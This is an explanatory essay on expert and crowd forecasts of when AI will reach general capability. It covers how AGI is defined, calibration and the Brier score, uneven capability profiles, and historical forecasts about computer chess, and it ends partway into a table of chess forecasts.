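# Expert forecasts of when AI moves from beating humans at single tasks to general capability, and how well calibrated they are

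## Narrow superiority, general capability and calibration

Narrow superiority means outperforming people, usually the best people, on one defined task. A program that beats every human player at the board game Go has it, though the program may be unable to do anything else, such as book a train or settle a complaint. An ordinary office worker would lose to it at Go but can do many other tasks passably and learn a new one within days. General capability means competence at or above the human level across most or all tasks of some stated kind, and a system that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so a forecast date for it means little unless the reader knows which tasks the forecaster had in mind.

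Surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets all now produce dates for when AI will move from beating humans at single tasks to general capability. The methods for judging whether to trust those dates come more from weather forecasting than from computer science.

The move from narrow superiority to general capability need not be a single step. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI models did on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found little sign of "crashing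 waves", abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks, and mostly "rising tides", steady improvement on many tasks at once. In mid-2024 models succeeded about 60% of the time on text tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%. This suggests that language models are more like an office worker who does many kinds of task than a program that only plays Go, though the study covers only work that a language model can attempt through text.

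### Why the date matters

Some policy decisions depend on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: strict near-term safety requirements, which assume AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment, which assumes it is further off. A government that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards, and it can't improvise every remedy, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. Preparing too early diverts money from present problems and may impose compliance costs that start-ups, unlike big firms, can't afford.

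The RAND team advises favouring investments that pay off on any timeline, such as public officials with the skill to evaluate AI systems. This is sensible, but the date still matters because, as the team concedes, many of these preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI may speed up AI research. If each advance also makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years. They say uncertainty about this creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers.

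### Reading a forecast over years

A forecast that names only one year is nearly certain to be wrong, and it gives a planner no idea how far off it might be. A probability forecast gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year. Plotted over time, these chances form a curve that can rise or flatten but can't fall, because if AGI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2041.

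People usually quote a few points on the curve, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% years. The forecaster sees a one in ten chance that AGI arrives by the 10% year. The 50% year is the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. It is not necessarily the most likely single year of arrival, which can fall well before or after the median. At the 90% year, the forecaster still sees a one in ten chance that AGI comes later or never. The distance between the 10% and 90% years shows how unsure the forecaster is, and a headline with only one date leaves this out.

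*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task ("high-level machine intelligence"). The pooled forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so quoting only 2047 leaves out the substantially earlier date to which they gave a one-in-ten chance. For machines taking over every occupation, rather than every task, the 10% year was 2037 and the 50% year was 2116.

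Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it arrives by a certain date, which is easy to overlook. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the year with even odds from 2050 to the late 2050s, a shift of seven or eight years. These results are rough because the published figures are medians of separate answers. The overall chance never reaches 90% this century, since it is only 80% by 2100.

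A group's forecast curve depends partly on the analyst's choices. Respondents typically supply a few points each, and the analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, the group that runs the researcher survey, rates the effect of each choice. It finds that the type of curve hardly matters but the method of combining the curves matters a lot, and it expresses very low confidence that the median is the better method. Its most confident recommendation is to show the range of individual answers along with the combined curve.

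### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. About 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen, and the same should hold for events given 10%, 60% or any other chance. The statistician A. P. Dawid uses this definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). It also applies to ranges. If a forecaster gives ranges with 75% confidence, the true value should fall inside them three times in four.

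Calibration alone is not very useful. Dawid notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasters also need discrimination, or resolution, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes in *Edge Master Class 2015* as skill at assigning much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

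The Brier score rewards both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by announcing something other than what they believed. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

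Here N is the number of events, f is the probability given for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer every time. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for a forecast with no information. The rule rewards honest forecasts, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by reporting exactly 30%.

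A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if three of them happen. The squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for each event that happened and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for each that didn't, so the score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. But these forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. A second forecaster gives 60% to five of the events and 0% to the other five, and all three that happen are among the first five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because three in five is 60%, but has a better (lower) score of 0.12.

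A standard breakdown of the score, which *How to measure metacognition* attributes to Murphy, explains the difference. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for discrimination. The table adds a third forecaster, who sorts the events exactly as the second does but is overconfident.

| Forecasts for the ten events | Outcome variance | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
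|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% for five, 0% for five | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% for five, 10% for five | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst calibration of the three but still scores better than the one who said 30% throughout. So knowing whether a group is well calibrated or overconfident isn't enough to tell whether its forecasts are informative.

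Brier gave nearly the same example, using real weather. It rained after three of ten forecasts. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and so gives scores twice as high as the modern scale. The actual forecaster scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

### The calibration problem

Measuring calibration requires many events, and AGI will arrive at most once. Asking more people doesn't help, because a thousand forecasts of one event still have only one outcome. Waiting is of limited help. If 2027 ends without machines that outperform humans at every task, that won't show that researchers who gave such machines a 10% chance by then were poorly calibrated, because they also gave a 90% chance to the outcome that occurred.

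Sarma and colleagues at RAND call this the calibration problem. Their review synthesises published work, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked. They divide the problem into three parts. First, no forecast of AGI has resolved yet. Second, skill at short, precise questions may not transfer to long, vague ones. A forecaster who judges well whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular exam by 2025 may still judge poorly when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. Third, AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting, and superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, lack expertise in AI. They find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of knowledge.

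This division is a bit too clean, since some people now specialise in forecasting AI. But the groups' forecasts do differ. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI could make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting specialist gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, says in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses, and that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

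These forecasts can only be judged indirectly, and the closest substitute is the record of forecasts about single tasks, such as a game, an exam or a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). Questions about single tasks resolve often enough to be scored. Tetlock says that questions that resolve cleanly tend to concern small things, each with only a little bearing on the large question, so he recommends asking them in clusters. With AI, people also disagree about how much bearing the small things have. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster benchmark gains. But someone can expect rapid gains and still think AGI is decades away because they consider benchmarks a poor proxy for it. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between the forecasters Eli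 Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Benchmark results can't settle a disagreement between people who predict the same results but differ on what they mean for AGI.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. This is a poor result for the experts, but most historical predictions were informal, had vague targets and were not scored, so they are weak evidence about careful probability forecasts. The predictions whose dates have passed are also a skewed sample, because as of 2026 only predictions of early dates can have failed. Someone who predicted 2060 in 1990 may be just as wrong, but we can't check yet.

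Another check is whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues plainly failed it when they put 69 years between machines that outperform people at every task and machines that could take over every occupation, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. But passing the check proves little, because a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong for years. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. If such a forecaster named a temperature each day that they considered the next day equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80% of days exceeded it, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts were too low. To stay consistent, the forecaster would have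 to attribute the whole run to chance.

The remaining substitute is forecasters' accuracy in other fields, where the evidence is good but mixed. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments on hundreds of geopolitical questions and scored the forecasts by the Brier rule, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did exceptionally well. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that the project's members were very well calibrated, as weather forecasters seem to be, and links overconfidence to how often people get feedback on their predictions.

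Knowing a subject well does not guarantee accurate forecasts about it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares what the leaders of medical trials predicted for their own trials with what happened. On average, they gave a 59.6% chance of reaching the trial's main goal, and 43.3% of trials reached it. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% did. Their forecasts showed some discrimination, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but their Brier score on the main goal was 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. AI researchers who forecast their own field are in a similar position but get less feedback.

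Superforecasters have the better record, and Tetlock reports that their probability estimates 400 days ahead were about as good as those of ordinary participants 80 days ahead. The tournaments lasted four years, so they cannot show whether that advantage holds over the decades that many AGI forecasts span.

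## How forecasters define general capability

A forecaster who gives a date for general capability needs a rule for when many narrow wins add up to it. That means deciding which tasks count, which people the machine must outperform, and whether it must outperform them at every task or only a certain share of them. These choices can move a date by decades even when two forecasters agree about how AI will progress. They also affect policy. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

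### Every task or every occupation

The strictest definition covers everything people do for a living. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They called this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the survey's 2047 date is the forecast for it. Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

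Another question concerned full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives when that holds for every occupation. The instructions about juries and adoption were the same as for HLMI, but other parts differed. Only HLMI respondents were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. FAOL respondents, unlike HLMI respondents, first had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences, if any, explains why the two answers are about 70 years apart.

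Other sources define HLMI differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. The forecasters' median date for HLMI under this definition was 2030.

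Even careful reviews confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues attribute Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2023 survey in one place, and in another they write that FAOL requires economic deployment, which respondents were told to disregard. The survey defines HLMI as AI that does every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply", which would include AI that does every task worse than humans but at lower cost.

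### The last task sets the date

If general capability means every task, it arrives when the last task falls. Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ be the years in which AI first outperforms people at each of n tasks. The year of general capability is then

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

and the chance that it has arrived by a given year is the chance that all n tasks have fallen by then.

Suppose general capability means beating humans at all 20 tasks on a list, and a forecaster gives AI a 95% chance of beating humans at each one by 2040. If the tasks are independent, the chance of general capability by then is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If AI will succeed at either all the tasks or none of them, the chance is 95%, even though the forecast for each task is the same. The chance falls to zero if AI never fails at more than one task, because the twenty 5% chances of failure then add up to a 100% chance that it fails at one of them.

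Something in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI progress stalls and AI masters none of the 20 tasks by 2040, and that the tasks are independent if progress doesn't stall. AI can still have a 95% chance overall of mastering each task by then, but its chance of mastering all 20 is now 64%.

Requiring AI to be able to do every task pushes the median date for general capability back. With 20 independent tasks, the chance that AI can do all of them reaches 50% only when the chance for each task is nearly 97%, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. With 1,000 independent tasks, the chance for each would have to reach 99.93%. The median date therefore depends on when each task's probability gets very close to 100%, and few forecasters have a considered opinion about how much later a task would reach 99.9% than 99%.

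Pooled forecasts can put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than a task it includes. The surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, but gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. These dates might be compatible, since HLMI only requires a machine to be better at such problems than mathematicians are, which it might be before it has solved any. Also, about 250 people answered on each task, against 1,714 on HLMI, so perhaps no single researcher gave contradictory answers. Still, readers should not treat the two dates as parts of one consistent forecast.

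### A share of the work

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a less demanding rule in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. For its survey of April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
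- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Nobody could test a system on every such occupation, so the forecast turns on a majority vote of the panel.

Requiring only 90% of tasks makes the definition much easier to meet. In the example of 20 independent tasks, the chance that AI can do at least 18 by 2040 is 92%, compared with 36% for all 20. But LEAP's rule applies to each occupation separately, so AI can fail a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still meet the definition, but not if it fails more than a tenth in any one occupation. If ten occupations are independent and each has a 92% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is only 46%, and there are far more than ten occupations.

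A system could also meet either LEAP's definition or HLMI without meeting the other. One that did excellent legal work at four times a lawyer's pay would be cheap enough for LEAP but too expensive for HLMI. If a system did everything cheaply but existed only inside a laboratory, it could be HLMI but would not meet LEAP's definition, because nobody could buy it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the year a capability first exists, the year widely used products include it, and the year it measurably changes the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

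A footnote in the institute's summary of the survey defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This changes the standard of comparison from a strong professional to the best human, and drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The main text ties the published dates to the two-part definition, so that is the definition to use when reading them. But a panellist who had the footnote in mind could reasonably have given a different year.

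### A bundle of tests

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that combines its users' predictions, counts AGI as having arrived when a single system can pass every test on a short list, so nobody has to judge whether AI can do all work. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the weaker version of the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market, uses the same rules as the stronger version.

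| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common-sense reading of ambiguous sentences | Average at least 90% on a large multi-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
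| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

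According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily pass the weaker set. The claim for the stronger set is only that some humans could pass it. Both require a "unified" system, meaning roughly one that could explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement keeps a combination of separate systems, such as a chess engine, a chatbot and a robot arm, from counting as general.

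AI has come closest on the written tests. Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, the multi-subject exam, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the required average. The obstacle to meeting the SAT condition may be the limit on SAT exams in the training data, because it is hard to enforce for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Ability is probably not the obstacle, since *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics.

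Conversation and robotics are further behind. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still open in October 2025, with a community estimate of May 2029. The stronger AGI question was still open in February 2026, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics is lagging. Because that question resolves only when AI can do every required task, forecasts on it now depend mostly on when AI can handle hard conversations and assemble model cars. Further progress on exams should barely change them.

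80,000 Hours considers the stronger definition too strict, because a system could do most remote office work and still fail to assemble the Ferrari. It also considers the definition too lax, because none of the tests involves carrying out a long project or having a new scientific idea, so a system could pass all four and be unable to do most remote jobs. Any checkable question has to define AGI narrowly, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes such forecasts too early for AGI in the broader sense. That seems right for the written tests, but the robotics test may make the forecasts too late.

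Companies can also train their models for a test once it is published. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Using a set of four tests makes a forecast easy to settle, but the set is also small enough for a company to train for.

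### Graded scales

Researchers can use a scale to record progress without first deciding whether AGI has arrived. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, presents a scale that rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does compared with people on a given task. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

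*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and "Emerging" is the level below Competent. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso system. The scale is useful here because it rates narrow and general capability separately, so a win at Go doesn't have to be treated as a step of known size towards AGI. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update placed AI only at Emerging AGI.

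The scale divides performance much more finely than generality, which is either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead. The phrase "most tasks" is also vague, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a system is Competent if one counts 55% of tasks as most and the other requires 90%.

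*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks and reporting what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is an easier standard than skilled adults. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so a system could beat the median adult in all ten faculties and still be a poor radiologist. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

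Hendrycks and colleagues measure progress toward AGI with a single score. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major clinical intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for a smaller set of abilities that would explain the pattern of scores. The abilities are grouped into ten domains, each contributing up to 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

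| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores for these two models only, so the 57% describes AI as it was in 2025.

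Critics object to adding up domain scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories. Its speed earns it nine points, but it is odd to call a system more generally intelligent for being quick when it can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that an average lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another.

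The criticism is fair for scores in the middle of the scale, but it does not affect the definition of AGI, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. Scoring systems by their weakest domain would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding a large improvement. The average is a reasonable measure of how much has been done, but a poor guide to how long the rest will take, since the missing points may be the hardest to gain.

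Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they measure human-level cognition, not economic value, and that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it should qualify. That is a large omission for a forecaster who cares about AI running projects on its own.

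### How closely abilities move together

The result in the 20-task example ranged from zero to 95%, depending on how the tasks relate. Much of the evidence suggests that abilities rise together. Mertens and colleagues studied thousands of text-based work tasks and found mostly broad improvement. In the scores above, seven of the ten domains rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none fell.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model one overall capability score. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores about 162. Such a score is most informative if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. But the calculation produces a single number whether or not they do, so having a score is weak evidence that a common ability lies behind it.

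High correlations between benchmarks would not settle the question either. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training behind them, which helps with nearly everything, so scores would correlate even between skills that have little else in common. Skills can also improve at the same rate and still reach human level years apart. If a system is 90% of the way to human level in one skill and 20% of the way in another, and gains five percentage points a year in both, the scores correlate perfectly, but the first skill reaches human level in two years and the second in 16.

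So a forecaster also has to look at how uneven, or "jagged", the current profile is. AI researchers took the term from a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's range, but they did substantially worse on tasks outside it. GPT-5's profile in the table is jagged too. It has full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which would be a very strange result for a person.

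The unevenness can shift from one model to the next. In *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) calls frontier capabilities "spiky". In Benaich's own use, Anthropic's Opus 5 was a step back from Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 was good again. This is one person's impression, but there is firmer evidence that some weaknesses lie outside the model. In a controlled coding study that Benaich cites, changing the tools, context and feedback available to a model, but not the model itself, raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%. Benaich expects many of today's weaknesses to disappear as models and the software around them improve.

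In the 20-task example, this evidence makes 36% look too low, because money, chips and better training methods improve most abilities together, and a slump in investment would slow them together. But 95% looks too high, because some of the slower abilities seem to be held back by separate problems. Robots need hardware and data from the physical world, and a model that can't store new memories may need a different design, not just more training. Leaving physical work out of the definition, as LEAP does, therefore removes some of the tasks AI is most likely to master last.

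### From tests to paid work

Tests of separate abilities have been a poor guide to whether AI can finish a job. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested abilities separately and put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI. The same month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judged the best agent's work at least as good as the human professional's in 2.5% of projects.

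The arithmetic of the last task also applies within a single job, because a project can fail at any step. A system can therefore do well on short tests and still be almost useless on whole projects. For example, if a project had 20 independent steps and an agent got each right 83% of the time, it would finish about 2.4% of projects without a mistake. This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent and agents can correct some of their errors.

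In the same illustration, raising the success rate per step from 83% to just under 96% would raise the share of finished projects to 41%. The actual index rose by about that much in 13 months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. It reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

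This is very fast progress on something much closer to real work than an exam. AI still falls some way short of LEAP's definition, which requires success on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, judged against a better-than-usual professional. Freelance projects also leave out much of what employees do, such as remembering what a client wanted last year. But a forecaster who relied on the 2.5% in late 2025 would have badly underestimated later progress, and relying on the 41.3% now could lead to the same mistake.

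### Whether there is a threshold at all

Some AI researchers think that "when will AGI arrive?" is the wrong question. They argue that if abilities stay jagged, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the many that exist, so there is no threshold to cross. Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI remains a coherent idea if it means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, and that a jagged system hasn't reached that level on every task yet. They accept that jaggedness makes it hard to tell how close a system is to AGI, and recommend that forecasters say exactly what they are predicting and track several capabilities.

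The reply works for "every task", but less well for the definitions that people find more practical. If AGI requires 90% of tasks, someone has to decide what counts as one task. Counting "write a legal brief" as five tasks instead of one changes the percentage even if the machine stays the same. If AGI is an average over domains, someone has to choose the weights. AGI is still a meaningful term, just as an exam is still meaningful when someone has to choose the pass mark. But there are several thresholds, each with its own date, so forecasters have to say which one they mean.

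Some prominent statements about AGI don't define it. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in reference to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research and advisory firm Forrester. Forrester agrees with Marcus about Huang but also criticises Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but in this dispute used ten requirements from a bet. Forrester argues that several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

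A month later, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) included a forecast with the same defect. The forecast, one of nine, reads in full "AGI 2027," and neither the list nor Benaich's launch essay defines the term. Another of the nine is that an agent, with no upgrade to its underlying model, will fail half as often on new tasks after working for customers for a month. That forecast makes clear what to measure, although people might disagree about which tasks to include.

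The report has graded its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its commentary on the grades says that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". "AGI 2027" gives a year but doesn't define AGI, so the graders could mark it a hit because the head of a chip company had declared that AGI had been achieved, or a miss because no system had yet assembled the Ferrari.

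## Forecasts about chess, Go and other games

Forecasts about AI are easiest to check in games, because a match has a winner and a date. In 1957, forecasters began predicting the year a computer would beat the world's best chess player, and by the 1990s they were doing so for Go. Almost none of these forecasts included a probability, so we can't measure their calibration in the strict sense, but we can count how many years each one missed by.

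### Chess

The first famous forecast came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who predicted in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints this along with their other ten-year predictions, about mathematical theorems, music and psychology. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after their deadline.

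The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already mocking Simon's forecast in 1965. Van den Herik recounts in *Computer chess* (2018) that Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, with the championship Simon had predicted only two years away. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to MIT's program Mac Hack Six in 37 moves. The loss embarrassed Dreyfus but didn't vindicate Simon's forecast, since the same program scored half a point from five games in a local tournament that year.

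Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he calls the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again. By 1998 he could defend the direction of the chess forecast, but not its date.

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, made a much better forecast. In 1968 he bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie took the other side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. A bet is more informative than a remark, because someone who stakes that much at even odds presumably thinks the chance of winning is well above 50%.

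Levy recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he later named 1997 as the first year when a program would win a match against a reigning champion, which would be exactly right. But Whitley (1993), summarising a book by Levy and Monty Newborn in the online chess discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, reports two other forecasts. In 1986 Levy extended a graph of programs' ratings and got 1994, and in a 1989 poll he answered 2014. The 1997 forecast may be genuine, but a forecaster who has named three different years is quite likely to have a correct one to recall.

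The best evidence of what chess experts as a group believed is the 1989 poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship. Their median answer was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding anyone who said "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, said 1994. The group was more confident than a panel at a 1984 computing conference, which could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

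Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, predicted 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he had moved his forecast to 2010–2020. His program could not judge an isolated passed pawn, which sometimes wins the game and sometimes just gets captured. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but the program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He allowed that Deep Blue's tactics might become overwhelming if it could look 14 half-moves ahead, but he doubted it would get there. He had therefore identified how the machine would win, but he based his date on the passed-pawn problem he knew from his own work.

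Ken Thompson, the co-inventor of Unix and a builder of chess machines, had also been a pessimist. Asked for a date at a computer chess championship around 1980, he said 2011, while by his own account everyone else was far too optimistic. mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, reported Thompson's view that brute force, or examining as many positions as possible, might have reached its limit. Kasparov made a worse mistake in January 1988, when, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), he was asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000 and answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

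| Forecaster | Made in | Year given for beating the world champion | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years too early |
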